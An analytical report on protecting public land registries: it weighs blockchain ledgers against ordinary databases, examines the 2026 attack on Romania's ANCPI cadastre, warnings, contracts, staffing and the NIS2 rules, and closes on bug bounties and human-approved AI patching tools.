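Dubai appears to have gone furthest. The newspaper Al Bayan reported in June 2026 that Dubai had registered some title deeds and linked them to blockchains, including the XRP network. The purpose is mainly commercial, to let investors buy shares in a property from about $500. The article relies on a cryptocurrency site and does not say how many deeds are involved, so it is weak evidence of scale. It also does not show how well the register would withstand an attack.

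Hanoi has been more careful, limiting the harm that a failure could do. In October 2026 the city approved a trial of Hyperledger Fabric, software for permissioned ledgers, in one procedure for registering changes to land records. Kinh Tế Đô Thị's *Hà Nội thử nghiệm blockchain trong quản lý hồ sơ đất đai* reports that the ledger will track the progress of files and will not replace the existing system.

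Elsewhere, property ledgers are still only proposals. The review *Blockchain Technology for Public Services* (2026) describes researchers' proposals for Australia and Kazakhstan. In the Kazakh proposal, a ledger shared by the justice ministry, a state corporation and a bank would cut the time needed to register a mortgage to one day.

### The case for a ledger

In an ordinary registry, one administrator may be able to rewrite any entry. A ledger can require several bodies to agree. Suppose five bodies each hold a full copy, and three must approve every entry. If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of taking over each body, the chance of controlling at least three is:

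10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Even an intruder who controls three bodies cannot quietly rewrite history, because the other two still have the old version.

A ledger also distributes copies of its records automatically. Konashevych gives the example of Ukraine's tax service, which lost 3 terabytes of electronic records, more than half a million documents, in a failure reported in 2016. Full copies at several other bodies or a good backup would have saved those records, though Indonesia's experience shows how many agencies fail to make backups.

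These advantages depend on different parties controlling the computers. In one common type of permissioned ledger, a single administrator decides which computers may approve entries, and could exclude all the others and rewrite the record. Konashevych cites a warning from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency that leading users often control such ledgers in practice. A ledger copied across five computers still has a single administrator if one contractor runs them all with one password.

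Public blockchains have no such administrator, but their history can also change. *From Transactions to Records* (2026) mentions an attack in January 2021 that reorganised the ledger of the cryptocurrency Firo, and a decision by Ethereum's users to override their ledger after a theft. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), a study of people who run computers for the Cosmos family of public blockchains, concludes that nobody can guarantee immutability on such networks. The danger of an attack is much smaller on a large network, because the attacker needs more computing power or more of the currency.

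### Objections and replies

If someone records a forged sale in a ledger, the ledger preserves it just as it would a real one. *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* (2026) makes the same point about product labels, that a ledger protects data after someone records it but does not make the data accurate. U4 reports that a land registry in Andhra Pradesh, India, had this problem. This weakness disproves the claim that a ledger prevents fraud, but it is not a reason to prefer an ordinary database, which has the same weakness.

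**Lost and stolen keys.** On a public blockchain, whoever has the private key (a secret code) controls the asset. If ownership of a house depended on a key, a thief who stole the key could sell the house, and the heirs could not sell it if the owner died without passing the key on. The usual solution is to let a registrar cancel a key and issue another. This works, but it gives the registrar the kind of power that public blockchains were meant to remove, and the registrar's key becomes the one an intruder would most want.

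**Court orders.** A court may annul a sale that the buyer refuses to reverse. Konashevych explains that on a pure blockchain only the key holder can move the asset, so the judgment has no effect there. A registry can solve this by letting the registrar add a correcting entry and treating the latest valid entry as the true one. *From Transactions to Records* points out that this preserves the full history, which is useful if someone appeals. *Redactable Blockchains* (2025) describes ledgers on which authorised people can change old entries. That seems worse for a land register, because it creates a tool for rewriting history when a correcting entry would satisfy the court.

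Anyone can read personal data on a public blockchain, and nobody can remove it. Konashevych suggests keeping the data elsewhere and putting only its hash on the blockchain. A plain hash is not enough, because some data has few possible values. Denmark's personal numbers have only about 365 million, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. The registry has to add a long random value to each entry before hashing it and keep that value secret. If it later deletes both the entry and the random value, the remaining hash reveals nothing about the person.

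Storing only hashes on the ledger protects privacy but gives up the extra copies that could be used to restore lost records. A permissioned ledger can hold whole entries without showing them to the public, but every participating body then has a copy that could be stolen. That risk may be acceptable for land titles but is hard to justify for diagnoses.

The bodies that run a ledger usually run the same program, so one flaw could let an intruder into all of them. In the example with five bodies, a 2% chance of such a flaw would raise the chance that an intruder controls at least three from 0.9% to about 2.8%, and the chance of losing all five copies from 0.001% to about 2%. The bodies could run programs from two independent suppliers, but few states would pay for that. An offline copy is a cheaper way to protect against total loss.

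Critics also cite capacity and cost. Konashevych put Bitcoin's capacity at about 220 million transactions a year, roughly what Ukraine's 300 public registries produced. This rules out recording every entry as a separate Bitcoin transaction, but not publishing hashes, because one root hash a day takes only 365 transactions a year, however large the register.

### A ledger or an ordinary database

The realistic alternative to a ledger is an ordinary database with immutable backups and hashes published outside the registry.

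| Event | Database, immutable backups and published hashes | Ledger with full copies at several state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder wipes the main data centre | Staff restore a backup and may lose the entries made since | Other bodies still have almost every entry |
| An intruder edits an old entry | An auditor notices at the next check | The other copies disagree at once |
| An administrator edits an entry made since the last published hash | Possible | Requires the agreement of other bodies |
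| Someone files a false sale with a stolen account | The registry accepts it | The ledger accepts it, unless another body checks the deed |
| A flaw in the software affects every live copy | Backups survive if they run on different software | Only an offline copy survives |

The ledger mainly adds fresher copies and lets several organisations decide together whether to accept each new entry. A registry can get most of the benefit of fresher copies without a ledger by sending every entry to a second organisation as it arrives. It can publish hashes every minute to leave an intruder less time to alter entries undetected. Shared decisions are harder to reproduce, but a state with one land registry, whose entries the courts already accept, has little need for them. Konashevych also asks how a government would choose the other organisations, and why an unelected organisation should have a say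 over a public record.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal register for AI agents, allows for a blockchain but argues that an independent registrar with digital signatures and replicated storage can keep the register without one, as land registries do. Konashevych and Poblet likewise preferred digital signatures in 2018 because signatures, unlike ledgers, already had standards and procedures for stolen keys.

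A ledger makes more sense where several bodies, such as the regions of a divided country, enter records and none trusts another to keep the only copy. Before choosing a ledger, a registry should price both designs and test how each recovers from a wiped data centre. Georgia did not compare the alternatives in 2016, but it could still do so before it moves its land titles to Hedera.

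## Staff, money and law for protecting registries

Most of the defences that Romania's land registry lacked in July 2026 were long established and cheap, and the state had known of weaknesses there for five years. In 2021 the National Cyberint Centre, the cyber arm of Romania's domestic intelligence service (SRI), found critical flaws and signs of earlier intrusions at ANCPI, the agency that runs the registry. It warned the prime minister, the responsible ministry and ANCPI. Such a warning protects a register only if someone at the agency takes charge of the problem, has the staff and money to fix it, and lets an outsider check the result.

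### Five years of warnings

Parliament's two IT committees questioned the agencies involved on 9 September 2026. The centre's head, Anton Rog, told them that the SRI had no record of an official reply from ANCPI (Agerpres, *Parliament/IT committee hearings*). The SRI says it was already warning about the cadastre under prime ministers Florin Cîțu and Nicolae Ciucă (Novacovici, 2026, *SRI spune că a anunțat criza de la Cadastru încă din perioada*), so a change of government did not lead to a repair.

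Irineu Darău, the acting minister for digital transformation, had given a slightly different account in July. As far as he knew, ANCPI had exchanged many letters in recent years with DNSC, the civilian cybersecurity directorate (Agerpres' *Digital Transformation minister*). Both accounts can be true, since ANCPI may have answered DNSC but ignored the SRI, or may have replied without fixing anything.

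It is unclear whether the 2021 warnings covered the flaw that the intruder used in 2026. That flaw became public in mid-2021, so a warning from the start of that year could not have covered it. But ANCPI then had five years to install the update, and a general review of its old software would probably have found the problem. The thousands of leaked passwords that Filip found online were another warning sign.

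Many other agencies also got such letters. Rog counted 1,304 warnings to public institutions since 2021, or between four and five a week. DNSC notified 2,400 national institutions of more than 40,000 flaws. According to a press release from Uniunea Salvați România (USR), the party whose MPs called the hearing, DNSC sent all of those notices in 2026.

That is an average of about 17 flaws per institution, and one update often repairs several. A competent administrator could work through a list that long in a few weeks, so the number of warnings does not explain why flaws stay open. But one institution may have hundreds of flaws, and a system that its maker no longer supports has to be replaced, which can take years.

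Radu Mihaiu, the USR deputy who chairs one of the committees, concluded that more than a hundred institutions could end up like ANCPI at any time. He blamed managers who do not understand the danger. His figure is an impression from the hearing, not a result of inspections, but it is small compared with the 2,400 institutions with known flaws.

Rog also told the committees that about 1,000 virtual servers had been deleted, ten times DNSC's count, so the higher number does have an official source. It is awkward that two state agencies disagreed so widely about the damage eight weeks after the attack.

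Slovakia also had a warning more than five years before ransomware shut down its cadastre's information system. In 2019, its auditors found major faults in the system and passed their findings to the police and prosecutors.

Warnings sometimes work. In March 2024 Ukraine uncovered Russian preparations to attack about 20 energy, water and heating companies in ten regions through the firms that wrote their software. Oleksandr Potii, the head of the country's cyber agency, told RIA that the response stopped the attacks, though he was describing his own agency's success. The case suggests that warnings get more attention when an intruder is already inside, because managers then have to act that day, whereas they can keep postponing a response to a letter about an old flaw.

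### Who was responsible for ANCPI's systems

Darău said that ANCPI was entirely responsible for finding and fixing its flaws. It is less clear who within the agency was supposed to do this. The central database ran on Oracle's equipment, and Oracle supplied updates and support. ANCPI's own IT staff were responsible for configuration, administration and day-to-day security, according to Păvălașc (2026), in *Platformele cu bazele de date ale ANCPI sunt furnizate de Oracle*.

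ANCPI also paid outside companies. Iorgoveanu lists two cyber protection contracts with the firm IT About IT, one for almost 950,000 lei in 2019 and one for 1.48 million lei in 2023. Another firm, Wing Leading Edge, had a 15.77 million lei contract to maintain e-Terra. ANCPI reportedly signed its latest security order on 30 April 2026, ten weeks before the break-in.

USR said in a press release that the agency had contracts worth tens of millions of euros for cybersecurity and maintenance. The three contracts above total about 18.2 million lei, or €3.6 million at roughly five lei to the euro. The two security contracts together cost about half a million euros. USR's claim looks too high based on these figures, though there may be other contracts.

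Half a million euros could have paid for a lot of updating, but neither the government nor ANCPI has explained what the contracts covered. Mihaiu said some components were not covered by any maintenance contract. If one company looks after the application, another the laptops, and a third supplies the database, each can do its job properly while nobody updates the login platform.

A registry can find such gaps by listing its components and recording who is responsible for each one, which contract covers it and when the maker's support ends. Any blank entry shows a gap to fix before an intruder finds it.

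In September the Social Democratic senator Marius Humelnicu asked why ANCPI's president had neither resigned nor been dismissed. The question was fair, given the warnings, but dismissing a president after an attack leaves the same servers in place and gives other managers a reason to hide incidents. Holding managers to account for unanswered warnings would be more useful, because it can happen before any damage is done.

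### Staff and pay

*DNSC funcţionează cu 20% din personalul prevăzut de lege* (Pană, 2026) reports that DNSC has 20% of the staff the law provides for and that attacks doubled in 2026. The directorate's own *Raport anual 2024* (2026) is more confident, stating that DNSC and its partners can cope with at least one major attack a week. It bases this on a two-week period in which they dealt with attacks on the Chamber of Deputies and on the health sector. Two attacks are weak evidence, and a team that can respond to one attack a week may still have no staff free for prevention.

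Following up on warnings takes many more people than sending them. If DNSC had ten teams and each inspected one institution a week for 45 weeks a year, they would make 450 inspections a year and need more than five years to visit all 2,400 institutions. With so few staff, DNSC would do better to start with the registers that many other services depend on.

Darău wanted the state to pay security specialists very well. Without professionals comparable to those in private companies, he said, "we only pretend to do digitalisation and cybersecurity". Ministers who want a bigger budget have a motive to say this, but auditors elsewhere have also found a shortage of such specialists.

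The Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic's *Land registry deposits delayed* (2025) examined how quickly officials registered changes of ownership from 2021 to 2023. The audit covered the Interior Ministry and 15 district offices.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases finished late | – | More than 116,000 (30%) | Nearly 40,000 (14%) |
| Unfilled posts for registration officers and registrars | 8 | – | 47 |
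| Share of applications filed electronically | 16% | – | 23% |

A registration officer needs a master's degree in law or in geodesy and cartography. The starting salary in 2024 was €1,107.50 a month before bonuses, and 10–15% of these officers left each year. The improvement in 2023 came mostly from a fall in applications, because higher interest rates had reduced demand for mortgages.

These officers do not run servers, and the auditors did not test the cadastre's defences. The findings still matter for security. Processing one electronic application took 12 outdated systems that were not connected to each other, and every one of them needs updates. An office that is already late with its cases will also resist any update that stops work for a day. After an attack, the same people have to type in the backlog. (Staff printed every electronic application, which the auditors rightly criticised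 as a waste. If the offices kept the printouts, they had an offline copy when the ransomware struck.)

Richer states have similar gaps. *Government cyber resilience* (UK National Audit Office, 2025) reports that independent assessments of 58 critical government systems found significant weaknesses. Departments ran at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. One in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or held by a temporary worker. British departments pay more than Slovak district offices but still cannot fill all their posts, probably because they compete with banks and technology companies for the same people.

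Money for equipment is easier to find after a disaster. *SRI lansează o licitaţie de 234,9 milioane de lei* (Pană, 2026) reported on 29 July 2026 that the intelligence service (SRI) was inviting bids for 234.9 million lei of work on the cyber resilience of public infrastructure. A tender that large takes months to prepare, so the SRI had probably planned it before the attack on ANCPI. It is worth almost 100 times as much as ANCPI's two security contracts. Spread evenly over 2,400 institutions, it would give each about 98,000 lei (€20,000), which would not pay one specialist for long.

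### What the law requires of public bodies

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets minimum cybersecurity duties for organisations that society depends on. It covers central government bodies of any size and places them in the stricter of its two classes. It also covers regional bodies if a failure could seriously disrupt important activities. Each member state decides whether to include local authorities. The directive excludes courts, parliaments and central banks. Germany's land registries belong to local courts, so they may fall outside it.

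An organisation under NIS2 must manage its risks, which includes keeping backups, controlling access and checking its suppliers. Its managers must approve these measures and oversee them. After a serious incident, the organisation has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. The national authority must have the power to inspect, to scan systems for flaws and to give binding instructions.

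ANCPI seems to have broken several of these rules, and the directive gives states the means to detect such violations. Yet DNSC had not inspected ANCPI before the attack, according to the journalist Stan. Bursa quotes Rus, a speaker at a 2026 conference, as saying that Romania had adopted the NIS2 law and was "very good at files", but that being protected was what mattered.

Penalties are weaker for public bodies than for companies. A company in the stricter class can face a fine of €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Managers in Austria can also be personally liable under the national law that applies NIS2 from October 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Article 34 of the directive lets each state decide whether to fine its public bodies. Authorities can temporarily ban negligent managers at companies but not at public bodies.

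This leniency is reasonable because a fine on a land registry moves money from one part of the state to another and leaves the registry with less to spend on repairs. But if ignoring a warning has no consequences, a busy manager will spend the time and money on something else.

Romania's Law 119/2026 requires every public body to list its websites, software, licences and hardware in a national inventory. The law was published on 3 July 2026, a week before the intruder entered ANCPI, and takes effect on 3 January 2027. Public bodies then have six months to make their entries, and must record later changes within 15 days. Each must appoint a digital representative to keep its entries up to date, and the head of the institution is liable if no one is appointed.

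The representative or the head is fined between 5,000 and 10,000 lei (about €2,000) for missing a deadline, according to CMS's *Romania implements public platform for digital infrastructure* (2026). The fine may worry an official who has to pay it personally, but it is trivial compared with the cost of replacing an old system.

The law's rule on funding is stronger. A system missing from the inventory cannot get money for modernisation, so an agency that wants to replace an old server has to register it first. A forgotten system may therefore stay outdated, but the agency can solve this by registering it late and paying the fine.

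After a warning about a piece of software, an institution first needs to know whether it has that software, which it can check in an inventory. An inventory would also help during a recovery, as managers in Ireland and South Korea learned when they had to work without one. But a central list of the state's computers is also useful to an intruder, so the law limits access to the sensitive entries. The inventory needs the same protection as the registers it describes.

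Ukraine acted faster against individuals. Within a month of the December 2024 attack, the justice ministry parted with the head of National Information Systems, the state enterprise that ran the country's property and civil registers. Ukrainian News' *Justice Ministry completes work on restoring registers* reports that the enterprise had also undergone a first audit and that an internal investigation was under way. "First" may only mean the first since the attack. If it was the enterprise's first security audit ever, it came very late for a body responsible for such records.

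Ukraine's parliament adopted Bill 11290 in March 2025 to create a network of cybersecurity specialists in every state institution that processes important data. This gives each institution someone to receive warnings, which ANCPI seems to have lacked. The network's success depends on Ukraine filling these posts while it also needs programmers for the war.

### A government cloud or separate agencies

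A state with few specialists can bring its registers together so that one good team can protect them. Romania had planned to do this, but e-Terra was still on ANCPI's own servers in July 2026. In March, officials of the Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania had said that e-Terra had moved to the government cloud. The party USR said in a press release that they lied, though they may have counted a partial move as a complete one.

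Announcing a move off old servers can make things worse if the move never happens. A manager who expects to abandon the servers by spring has little reason to spend money on them in autumn. Anyone who relied on the March announcement would also have thought the problem was solved. An outsider could have checked the claim in an afternoon by looking at where the application was running.

USR senator Ciprian Rus argued that a timely move would have prevented a shutdown on this scale. He added that ePay would have posed no risk if ANCPI had taken payments through Ghișeul.ro, the state's shared payment site. The second argument is stronger, because the intruder came in through ePay's login platform, and closing ePay would have removed that entry point. The intruder might have found another way in, but one well-maintained payment site is easier to defend than a separate site for each agency.

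Staffing is the best argument for centralising. To have one person watching alerts at all times, an agency needs 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week ÷ 40), or at least five once holidays and illness are included. Fifty agencies would need 250 people to keep one on duty in each. A shared centre with 25 people could keep five on duty at all times, and they would see attacks often enough to become good at recognising them. ANCPI's intruder worked through a weekend, when such a centre would have been most useful.

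The main objection to centralisation is that a single failure affects everyone, as happened after the Daejeon fire and the attack on Indonesia's data centre. A central team also knows each register less well than the people who use it every day, so it may notice an administrator logging in at 3 a.m. but miss a false mortgage.

An agency that moves a registry to the cloud is usually still responsible for its own software and accounts, including updates to the application. The cloud provider maintains the buildings, the physical servers and perhaps the operating system. ANCPI and Oracle divided responsibilities in much the same way. An agency that assumes the provider handles everything may be less safe than it was before the move.

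On balance, a state with few specialists should centralise monitoring, login systems and routine updates, and keep at least one backup of each register outside the central team's control. Registrars should stay responsible for the accuracy of the entries. Small agencies gain most. An agency that already has a competent team, fixes security flaws quickly and passes inspections has less to gain and could reasonably keep doing this work itself.

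### Rewards and AI tools for finding flaws

In June 2026, a month before the attack on ANCPI, DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, warned that new technologies, including AI, bring a wide range of vulnerabilities (Agerpres' *DNSC's Cimpean* (2026)). AI tools can also find flaws before intruders do, as they did in PHP. On 2 November Romania's Senate passed a bill that would let DNSC pay people who report flaws in public systems. The Chamber of Deputies has the final vote.

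According to Agerpres' *Senat* (2026), the bill lets DNSC include a system in the programme only if everyone with the right to authorise testing agrees in writing. This is sensible because strangers testing a live register could break it. But an agency that ignores warnings can also refuse consent, so the programme may mostly test the agencies that need it least.

The bill also bans password guessing, phishing and moving from one system to another outside the programme. A participant could have reported the flaw in ePay's login platform. The reused passwords and the open route to the systems that controlled all the servers did more of the damage, but they would probably have gone unreported, so DNSC would still need inspectors to find them.

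More searching helps little if nobody makes the repairs. Suppose an agency has 17 known flaws, the Romanian average, and the other figures are invented:

| Case | Flaws found a month | Flaws repaired a month | Known flaws left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| AI helps only to find flaws | 9 | 4 | 77 |
| AI helps to find and repair them | 9 | 12 | 0, after about six months |

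The agency in the second row is at least as secure as the one in the first, because the extra flaws were there before anyone found them. It can be safer if it repairs the worst ones first. But its staff now have a list of 77 problems and time to fix only four a month. A list that long is easy to ignore, and it would be valuable to a thief.

AI could help more with the steps after the warning. A model can compare each notice with the agency's inventory, discard notices about software the agency doesn't have, and rank flaws that anyone on the internet can reach first. At ANCPI, an internet-facing login platform with a publicly known flaw should have been at the top of that list. A model can also prepare an update, test it on a copy of the system and check that it worked. This could reduce a scarce specialist's work from a week to a day.

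Tools alone could not have removed some of the obstacles at ANCPI. When a manufacturer stops producing updates for a product, somebody has to buy a replacement, and somebody has to accept that notaries will be without the register on a Saturday while staff install it. A manager who did not respond to the SRI's letter could also fail to respond to a report from a model.

An AI agent that installs updates by itself also needs administrator rights on many machines. ANCPI's monitoring software had such rights, and the intruder broke into it. A registry with few staff should first let the agent work on a test copy and have a person approve each change to the live system. The agent's account should have no access to the backups.
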